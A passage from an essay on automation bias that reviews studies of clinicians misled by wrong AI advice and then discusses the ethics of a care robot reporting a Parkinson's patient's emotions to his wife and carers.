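The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the last column is a rough calculation from the other figures.

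| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Someone who copied every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Following a wrong suggestion is a commission error, and even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The two less experienced groups would have done better to copy every suggestion, because they did not follow about a fifth of the right suggestions and still misjudged most of the images that came with wrong ones.

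These figures do not measure how often radiologists go wrong in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice but not with no advice. If the inexperienced group could have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 20, which together make up the 60-point gap.

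A BI-RADS category resembles an emotion report in that both label something ambiguous, but the radiologists could see the image for themselves.

Language models give advice in sentences, as a robot might. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Doctors who could see ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

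Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It does show that the training was not enough, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a leaflet supplied with a robot will keep families alert.

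### Reasons that make a wrong answer convincing

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used deliberately biased models to test whether clinicians catch more errors when software shows its reasons. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of them saw the software's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

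*From model failure to system harm*, a later paper on the safety of AI in health care, reports that the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that the image-based explanations did not significantly protect people from the wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model and explanations. Even when an explanation accurately shows what the software looked at, a clinician may still be unable to tell that the conclusion is wrong.

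Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined a more persuasive kind of reason, the cited source. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after reading CORA's answer and judging whether each cited source supported it. Across all 736 decisions, the share that were correct rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

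Whether the doctors gained or lost depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was generally sensible to rely on the citations. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But relying on citations misled doctors when a wrong answer came with a plausible source. There were few such cases, however, and the researchers did not assign support at random. A doctor who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support in a citation, so the table may overstate the citations' effect.

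A robot could back up its reports in a similar way. Suppose it tells the wife that her husband is low, and adds that he sighed four times after lunch and spoke half as much as yesterday. She remembers the sighs. A contented man might also sigh and talk less after eating too much, but she would probably find this report harder to dismiss than "He is low" alone.

A machine's explanation can also help doctors reach the right diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with the likeliest first, or a step-by-step argument. Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument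 did best, scoring 12.2 points above those who worked alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of their answers matched it. Among radiologists who saw the list, between 63% and 80% of answers matched the first item when it was wrong.

The model was wrong about five cases in one format, seven in another and four in the third, so the radiologists did not always face the same mistakes. Some mistakes are also easier to make than others, with or without a machine. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that lists are dangerous in themselves.

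### When the doctor would have been wrong anyway

A doctor who agrees with a machine's wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested likely diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations.

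When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of doctors' first diagnoses agreed with it if they could see it. But 38.8% agreed with it even when they could not. Most of the agreement therefore reflected mistakes that the case itself invited. The remaining difference of 17 points may be over-reliance, though with so few doctors it was not statistically significant. (Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations. The assistant did raise the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%.)

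A randomised trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the software's help, and it displayed a wrong answer 120 times. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of those cases, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had already been wrong without help. Only 12 changed from right to wrong, while 477 diagnoses in the whole trial changed from wrong to right.

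The pathologists gave up only 12 correct diagnoses partly because they had so few to begin with. At most 39 of their 120 unassisted diagnoses could have been correct, so they gave up at least 31% of the correct ones. Chanda's doctors gave up 17 of 48, or 35%, in the same position. The two rates are similar although one group examined tissue and the other read text, and both are far below what a quick reading of the mammography experiment would suggest.

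Shared mistakes matter a good deal for emotion reports. If the wife and software trained on strangers' labels both read the husband's still face as gloomy, she is likely to feel that her reading was confirmed, even though his slack lips may have misled them both. An experiment that counted changed minds would record no harm, because the software did not change hers. But she may now be less willing to believe her husband when he says he is fine.

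### Doctors who improved on bad advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. But the advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organs and those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely, who are the patients whose doctors would most want advice.

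The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. A doctor who always followed the software's single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw that recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without any advice, though that difference could be due to chance.

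Doctors who saw the software's advice chose its exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors who had not seen it, and the increase was about as large for bad plans as for good ones. But when the plan was poor, many chose a similar one, with somewhat more fluid or a different drug dose, and this was often better. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me".

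Two other formats, which the researchers had expected to leave doctors more freedom to reason, worked less well. Doctors who saw a list of two or three options to consider leaned towards those options, whether good or bad. Other doctors saw a list of treatments to avoid. When it wrongly included a good treatment, the share who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, which shows that a warning can also cause a commission error.

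The wife might be able to improve on a bad report in the same way. If the robot reports that her husband is sad, she might look again and decide that he is tired. The sepsis doctors could do this because they had the patient's readings in front of them and knew what each treatment does. She would need comparable information, and because her husband's face is masked, she would have to rely mostly on what he says and what she knows of his day.

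Doctors also do worse when they reject correct advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with ordinary reference materials scored 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone, but Goh and colleagues suggested, among other explanations, that the doctors may have asked it poor questions or held on to their first impressions.

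### What people miss when the machine finds nothing

Omission errors happen when people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Fewer experiments have looked for them than for the errors described so far, which all began with something the machine displayed. Sánchez reviews a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the software missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The drop is large, but the study cannot give a reliable rate for ordinary clinics because it had only ten readers and used a set of cases enriched with errors.

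Older software had similar effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified on their own. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision software, uses "AI Omission Trust" to mean treating a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance.

An alert system can miss problems for a long time before anyone realises. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that staff had not discovered this because a doctor sees one alert and one patient at a time, and cannot judge from the bedside how a system performs across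 thousands of people.

A family has only one patient to follow, so the wife could in principle keep a tally. But sepsis eventually becomes apparent through blood tests or the patient's collapse, whereas her husband's low mood one afternoon may leave no trace unless he mentions it. If she receives alerts at work, she may not think to ask about a day when none came.

AI software can cause readers to miss some cancers and still improve screening overall. The largest trial of AI in breast screening, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, with 44% less reading work. Its sensitivity was also higher, at 80.5% against 73.8%, so its readers gained more detections than they lost when the software flagged nothing. The researchers could establish this because they followed the women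 and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings.

### Did expertise protect anyone?

Experience helped in the mammography experiment but did not solve the problem. It protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave 19 unremarkable ratings with and without the software.

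Thirty readings per group is a small sample, and the two studies disagree about how well the most experienced readers can resist the software's influence. Both suggest that beginners are the most susceptible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, similarly concludes that trainee doctors and non-specialists may gain the most from the software but may also be the most likely to accept its output uncritically, though only three of the studies it covered addressed this point.

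Experts have a second way to reach the answer. A senior radiologist can recognise a harmless widening of an artery even if the software has marked it. The wife has known her husband for decades, but much of what she learned was how to read a face that no longer moves as it did, and even professionals who know Parkinson's disease misjudge patients with facial masking. Her experience would protect her mainly when she can use something other than his face, such as knowing that he always goes quiet after a good visit.

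Psychologists would make a closer comparison than radiologists, because judging feelings is part of their job. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns them about commission and omission errors in their own work. But it demonstrates these errors with a trial of physicians' diagnoses, so applying the evidence to psychologists requires the same kind of analogy as applying it to families.

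### Whose words were they?

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who speaks little or not at all as they type or point to letters. The method spread in the early 1990s, mainly among people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities. Some who had never been known to read began to produce whole sentences. Parents who had waited years to hear from a son or daughter received messages of affection, jokes and opinions.

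No one could tell from the sentences alone who was composing them, because two people were moving the same hand. To find out, researchers showed the helper one picture and the disabled person another, without letting either see the other's, and asked the disabled person to type what he or she saw. The two pictures were the same in some trials and different in others. For example, the disabled person might see a key while the helper saw a cup.

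In controlled tests, the disabled person and the helper holding their hand as they typed were each shown a picture. When the pictures matched, the typed word was often right. When they differed, the word repeatedly followed what the helper had seen, and the disabled person's own picture made no difference. Most helpers were sincere. They had been steering the hand without realising it, and some were devastated to find out.

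Supporters of the method objected that a test is stressful, that it signals distrust, and that people with autism may struggle to find the name of an object. These problems could explain a blank or a wrong word, but not how a person came to type the name of a picture that only the helper had seen. The trials with matching pictures also show that the pair could do the task under test conditions as long as the helper knew the answer.

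Some typed messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and authorities separated children from their families because of accusations the children had not made. Other families planned schooling and treatment around the tastes and wishes expressed in the messages. Because everyone believed these were the person's own, nobody was trying to find out what the person really wanted. Professional bodies, including the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, advise against the method, but some families continue to use it.

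Of the documented failures, this one is most like a robot's report of emotion. The disabled person could not easily contradict the message, and the parents had no separate account to compare it with and badly wanted it to be true. Most importantly, nobody could see the helper's contribution, so everyone thought the helper was only relaying the message when the helper was interpreting. The wife might make the same mistake about her robot.

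Unlike a human helper, a robot's software has no wish for the husband to be happy and does not move his hand. The people who labelled its training data and decided what it should report influence it beforehand. A manufacturer can also keep a record of exactly what the robot received and inferred, whereas no helper could have recorded an unconscious push. Researchers could run a version of the picture test on the robot.

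Evidence from medicine suggests that labelling advice as a machine's or a person's makes little difference to how much people rely on it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice that humans had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried. Families who believed a helper's typing probably made a mistake that people also make with machines.

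A machine go-between has also worked in ordinary care without obvious trouble. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted medical consultations. To check whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's text, the researchers compared clinical notes from consultations with and without it. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the comparison could miss a small influence on individual decisions. The doctors could also question the patient in person, a check that was missing in facilitated communication because the patient's answers came through the helper.

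### Losing the habit of looking

People who rely on a machine may also become worse at doing the task without it. For medical AI, Sánchez's search found direct evidence of this in only one study, on colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work. In one trial of 685 patients, the software raised the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another, of 1,058 patients, it raised the share from 20.3% to 29.1%.

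Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and some in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After they introduced it | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences. One explanation is that doctors had come to wait for the software's marks and were searching the screen less actively.

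Other explanations are possible. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and it compared two short periods in one country. Detection could have been falling already, or could vary with the season. The patients may also have differed, because once a centre has the software, doctors might use it for those most likely to have adenomas. They would then find fewer adenomas in the examinations they still perform without it, even if their skill had not changed. The study did not test whether detection recovered after a period without AI, so "loss of skill" may be too strong a term for the lapse of a habit that could return within weeks. The scoping review of human-AI collaboration found that researchers had raised the loss of skill only occasionally and had not evaluated it prospectively.

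Even if the fall is real, the software may be worth having. Suppose it raises detection by 14 points when it is on, and exposure to it lowers detection by six points when it is off. Average detection would still improve if doctors used it in more than about 30% of examinations. With the smaller gain of nine points, the threshold would be about 40%. These figures combine results from different hospitals and only illustrate the trade-off, which depends on how often the software is unavailable.

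Something like this may also happen to family carers, but that is conjecture. No study here followed relatives before and after they began using a robot that reports emotion, and findings from screening clinics may not apply to a marriage. A wife who gets a report every evening may stop noticing the small signs she used to go by, such as whether her husband finishes the crossword or hums while he washes up. She would need those signs most in a hospital ward where the robot is not allowed, or after a software update that has made it less accurate.

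In her case, losing some of the skill might do no harm. She would do well to drop the habit of reading gloom into his still face. The habit worth protecting is asking him how he is and waiting through a long pause for the answer. A robot that only reminded her to go by his words, as Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz suggest, would leave her to listen to him and judge his mood herself, so she would get more practice at it.

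## What can a wrong or slanted report do to the patient?

A robot's report can be accurate and still give a clinician a poorer opinion of the patient. *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes* (Chita-Tegmark, Ackerman and Scheutz, 2019) tested this with a scripted conversation shown as text on a screen. A health care provider asks for a robot's report on a patient's treatment, and the patient agrees. The report is either task-centred, focusing on how faithfully the patient has followed the plan, or patient-centred, focusing on the patient's needs and choices. Both versions give the same number of lapses in taking medication and exercising.

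The 188 online participants each saw one version, then rated the patient on qualities such as honesty, competence and hostility. In a second step, 254 people read similar reports about a dieter, a dance student or a volunteer firefighter in training. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher is more favourable.

| Person described | After a task-centred report | After a person-centred report |
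|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.53 | 1.93 |
| Dieter | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| Dance student | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Trainee firefighter | 1.49 | 1.92 |

The wording accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's opinions of the patient, and about 7% in the second step. If someone picked one participant at random from each of the two patient groups, the one who had read the patient-centred report would have the better opinion of the patient about 69% of the time. The difference for the dieter was not significant on its own. The researchers suggest that participants may have sympathised with dieters whatever the robot's wording, but the evidence that dieting differs from the other cases is weak.

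Trust in the robot hardly changed, averaging 1.97 after the patient-centred report and 1.80 after the task-centred one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second step, the wording accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust, and the effect was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for age and gender. Participants did see the robot as more emotionally intelligent after the patient-centred report, rating it 1.53 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.17 after the task-centred one. A report can change people's opinion of a patient with little or no change in how much they trust the robot, so a wife who asked herself only whether she trusted the robot would not notice its wording influencing her.

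The patient was invented, so nobody can establish which opinion was fairer. The patient-centred report may also have been more informative, because Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe it as emphasising the patient's difficulties as well as choices, and the reason someone missed a dose matters to how we judge them. If so, the bare list of lapses misled people by leaving out those difficulties. An emotion report could mislead in the same way. "He was withdrawn this afternoon" and "He wanted a quiet afternoon" could both describe a man who spoke little, but a doctor would probably think of depression only after the first.

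The participants were not clinicians and knew nothing about the patient beyond the report. The wife knows her husband well, so a robot's phrasing should affect her less. A nurse on her first shift with him is more like the participants.

### How an impression can affect care

The patient's apparent mood can influence medical decisions without doctors realising it. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues cite a survey about admission to intensive care, in which doctors ranked a patient's emotional state as an important consideration only 6% of the time. But they were almost three times as likely to recommend admission when the patient was described as upbeat and courageous rather than sad and discouraged. In an older study, doctors recommended more follow-up visits and calls for simulated patients who seemed likable and competent.

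People other than doctors may react differently. When members of the public watched interviews with seriously ill patients, they were slightly more willing to help those who showed negative feelings than those who showed positive ones. They offered the least help to patients who showed little feeling, and a man with a masked face looks that way all the time. A robot that supplied any expression might therefore make strangers more willing to help him, though a false report of gloom might count against him with a doctor.

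Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz see an opportunity for robots to draw attention to patients' positive qualities. There is little harm in a robot mentioning that a man used to build boats, but if it describes his mood as better than it is, it could hide distress that his doctor needs to know about.

None of these studies followed the whole path from a robot's wording to a treatment decision. Research on medical records addresses a similar problem, since a written description can influence people who have not yet met the patient. Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, read 600 notes by 138 physicians and identified five ways the physicians expressed negative feelings about patients, including disapproval and casting doubt on what the patient had said. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising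 terms about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in one in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients.

The effect of such language on treatment is less certain. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* compared 221 hospital encounters with and without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often patients started medication for addiction, left against medical advice or returned within 30 days. But most of the terms were mild and the hospital had a strong addiction service, so the study offers only modest reassurance about a robot's mood summary in a patient's file.

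### What different errors can cost

A false alarm is a report of distress that the patient does not feel. If the robot repeatedly reports that the contented husband is low, his doctor might prescribe an antidepressant, and he would risk the side effects without any benefit. In psychiatry the consequences can be more serious, because clinicians can sometimes treat people against their will.

Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, discuss software that infers mental illness from data collected by phones and wearable devices. In a study they describe, Henson and colleagues used phone data to look for signs of relapse in 63 people with schizophrenia. The method caught 89% of relapses, but its specificity was 75%, so it raised a false alarm in a quarter of the cases without one. Changes in phone data can have simple,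 innocent explanations. Someone who has just left hospital with a broken leg will move less and see fewer people, and a phone left on a table can make its owner seem to be asleep. The patient could easily explain this if somebody asked and believed the answer.

If the robot misses a patient's distress, that distress may go unattended. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* gives a hypothetical case in which a patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts and asks for help. A model predicts a low risk, based partly on an old diagnosis. The staff give the prediction more weight than the patient's own plain report and send the patient away to outpatient care. Similarly, a wife could discount her husband's statement that he feels dreadful if the robot has just reported that he is content.

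People can also dismiss a patient's complaint when no robot is involved. In *Testimonial Injustice and Its Harms in Hemodialysis Patients in Japan*, patients said that staff disregarded headaches or loss of appetite because they assumed that people on dialysis were stable. Such dismissals may delay examinations and leave patients undertreated. A reassuring report from a robot would give busy staff another reason to assume that a patient is stable.

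A robot gives a wrong label when it correctly detects that something is the matter but misidentifies it. Suppose the husband's medication is wearing off and he is stiff and in pain, but the robot reports that he is annoyed. His wife, who has just asked him to hurry up, apologises sharply. He insists that he isn't annoyed, but he sounds annoyed to her, and they quarrel while he is still in pain.

A report that contradicts what the patient feels may itself upset him. *Improved Emotional Alignment of AI and Humans* (2024) cites research that associates emotional invalidation, in which other people dismiss or reject someone's feelings, with emotional distress. This association doesn't show that invalidation causes distress, since people in distress may also be quicker to feel dismissed. Still, a patient whose family already misreads his face would probably find it hard to have a robot contradict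 him too.

If the reports have consequences, the patient may start to display feelings for the robot to detect. *From Regulation to Support* (2025) cites the concern that emotion recognition at work could add to employees' "emotional labor", the effort of showing the feelings an organisation expects. At home, the husband might notice that his wife worries less when the robot hears him make cheerful remarks, and so make more of them. If the robot comments on his silences, as the Georgia Tech rules required, he might learn to keep talking when he would rather rest.

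If he successfully hides how he feels, the robot's record also becomes inaccurate. The robot reports that his mood is improving while he feels the same or worse, and the days when he tries hardest to hide a low mood look like his best. By then, his wife may be somewhat out of practice at noticing the signs herself.

### Who has the last word on a feeling?

When the husband says he is fine and the robot reports that he is low, many people would say he should have the final word. They could mean that he is more likely to be right, because he feels the emotion directly and knows what caused it, or that he has a right to settle the question even if he is sometimes mistaken. Better software might weaken the claim about accuracy, but it would not necessarily affect his right to decide.

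Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, bases the right on the limits of measurement. The people who label training data for emotion software often disagree. Suppose 60% of all possible readers would label "It was lovely having them here" as joy and 40% would label it as relief. A developer who asked ten readers would get only a rough estimate of that split. Asking more readers would improve the estimate but would not remove the disagreement.

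Inoshita calls the remaining part irreducible. A program's high confidence when it reports "joy" is not evidence that it has settled what the readers could not. Inoshita adds the moral premise that we must not treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. The person who has the feeling also knows context that the readers lack, so Inoshita concludes that the final interpretation belongs to that person.

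The argument is strongest against a robot like the Tufts prototype, which learned from strangers' ratings of sentences. But disagreement among strangers shows only that the sentence is ambiguous to them, not that the husband knows whether he feels joy or relief, so the conclusion depends heavily on the claim about context. Part of the argument would not apply to a robot trained on his own past answers, because its labels would come from him. Inoshita accepts that a machine may have limited authority where little irreducible disagreement remains.

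Kim, whose earlier work Inoshita discusses, bases the same right on autonomy and dignity. On that view, the husband has the final say about what he feels, even if the software becomes very good at predicting it. This seems the firmer basis for a right, although his wife is still free to wonder privately whether he is mistaken.

### When disbelief becomes an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Slack and Barclay repeat a medical example in which a wheelchair user goes to a clinic with a rash and believes it is an allergic reaction, but the clinician ignores this and assumes that the chair has been rubbing the skin. They also note that disabled people often rate their quality of life only slightly below other people's, while health professionals rate it much lower and do not believe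 what disabled people tell them.

Slack and Barclay argue that software could make such injustice more common in psychiatry. Clinicians there often treat a patient's disagreement as a symptom of the illness. Supporters of the software describe its data as objective and patients' reports as subjective, although few of these tools have been clinically validated. A patient's denial of depression can then count as further evidence of it.

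Repeated disbelief could also change how the husband sees himself. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes De Proost and Pozzi's concern that people who feel unheard because others give priority to an AI may gradually lose confidence in their own knowledge. If the husband is told every evening that he is low, he might begin to wonder whether he is. The worry is plausible, but the review does not measure how often this happens.

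*Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* points out, however, that doubting a patient is a testimonial injustice only if the doubt comes from prejudice, and that a physician may rightly doubt what a patient reports during psychosis, for example. Slack and Barclay do not try to settle whose account should prevail in a disagreement.

Whether the wife wrongs her husband by believing the robot therefore depends on her reasons. If he has often told her that he was fine, then admitted the next day that the robot had been right, she can fairly use that as evidence about his answers. But if she disbelieves him because his face looks gloomy, or because she assumes that ill people cannot know their own minds, she is treating him unjustly.

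The case is harder if the wife has no such prejudice but the people who labelled the robot's training data did. If she relies on the robot in good faith, she passes on their prejudice without sharing it. Fricker's account doesn't fit this case well because it locates the prejudice in the listener. Her husband still loses credibility, and the developer who chose the labels seems more to blame than she does.

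### Could the robot help people believe him?

Dementia, alexithymia or tact can distort self-reports. In the schizophrenia study, unusual changes appeared significantly more often in the phones' records of movement and social contact than in patients' survey answers. Patients may not have noticed or mentioned the changes. But the phones may also have recorded more meaningless irregularities, such as those from a phone left on a table, so the difference does not show that the phone records were more accurate than the patients' answers.

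The usual problem for a man with a masked face is that people believe him too little. A robot that confirmed his words, or reminded listeners to attend to them, could restore some of the credibility he loses because of his face. The 2019 experiment gives this idea some support, because a robot's respectful wording improved people's opinion of a patient.

The robot's help can harm the patient if people come to believe him only when the robot agrees. Suppose he truthfully says he is fine on 100 occasions and the robot agrees on 80. People might then wrongly doubt him on the other 20.

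| | Robot would agree (80 occasions) | Robot would disagree (20 occasions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times his wife believes him without the robot | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Times she believes him with the robot | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The robot has done him some good, because his wife believes him much more often overall. But on the 20 occasions when the robot is wrong, she believes him only twice, compared with ten times before. A study that measured only the overall gain would show that the robot had made him more credible, but not that his wife believes him less when the robot is wrong. A courier would avoid this particular problem because it would pass on his message without offering a competing opinion.

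### Who receives the report?

A patient may want to keep a feeling private even if the robot reads it perfectly. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, challenges the assumption that social life would benefit if people's feelings were more transparent. The husband may be disappointed by a grandchild's present but thank her warmly. A robot that accurately reported his disappointment would hurt the child and undo his kindness.

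Patients also decide what to tell their doctors. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), an interview study of medical sensing tools, one person described this choice as a meaningful process that clinicians should leave to patients. Another worried that tools used at home would reveal sensitive matters unrelated to health. Masking complicates the issue because it already hides feelings that the husband would like to share. He may welcome a robot's reports of his pleasure but still object if it reveals his fear.

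Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, found a conflict over confidentiality in a Swiss nursing home. They consulted 23 people, including five residents and eight caregivers, about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. One resident expected the robot to keep their conversations confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition. They wanted the robot to notify them when a resident was unwell.

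The exception is broad enough to cover nearly every emotion report. A resident might tell the robot she is lonely, believing the conversation is private, while the staff regard her loneliness as part of her condition. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot. They propose that the robot ask for consent before sharing such information, and that residents' privacy take priority.

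Asking for consent is a sensible start, but if the robot asks "May I tell the nurse that you are feeling low?" in front of other people, it reveals the reading to all of them. The resident may also find it hard to refuse if she depends on the staff who want the information. The study covered one nursing home and a robot that was not yet in service, so it shows that people can hold these conflicting expectations, but not how common they are.

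The patient's trust in the robot will also depend on who is responsible for it. *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds a third party, the deployer, to the usual pair of user and robot. The deployer is whoever the user considers responsible for the robot and its use. In the husband's case, that could be his wife, a clinic, a care home or the manufacturer.

Their main evidence comes from factories. The same research team planned to have three groups do the same task, guiding a robot arm to pick up bolts. University staff and students raised few concerns. Workers at a manufacturing firm feared that their employer would use poor results to choose whom to dismiss. They agreed to take part after workshops with the researchers, who promised that the firm would see only combined results. At an aerospace firm, a dispute between management and the union over automation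 prevented the study from starting.

The robot was the same each time, so its reliability cannot explain the different reactions. But the workplaces differed in many other ways, and Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested their model. They also asked 11 young adults to build Lego models of robots that provide care. Several participants first imagined a robot that would keep people's secrets better than a human would. When the researchers asked them to reverse their stories, one participant realised that a manager might exploit what the robot had learned about the staff.

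Patients have similar reasons to ask who will see a report. If the wife owns the robot and only she receives its reports, a wrong one may cause a quarrel that she and her husband can settle themselves. If a care home owns it, the same report may enter his file and affect how staff treat him for months. The home also has its own interests. A manager who fears blame for missing a depressed resident may want the robot to report every slight sign of sadness, while one who is short of nurses may prefer fewer alerts.

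An organisation could even use accurate reports against the patient's interests, for instance by asking him to accept a cheaper room when the robot reports that he is cheerful. Greater accuracy would make this misuse more effective. In *Emotional Injustice*, Pismenny, Eickers and Prinz define emotional injustice to include using emotions to treat people unjustly.

A robot that listens for the husband's feelings at the kitchen table also hears his wife, and she may not want his clinic to learn how tired she sounds. The relatives in the Swiss study all disliked the idea of giving the robot information about their families, although none of them would have been its patient.

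## When should a person accept, check or override the report?

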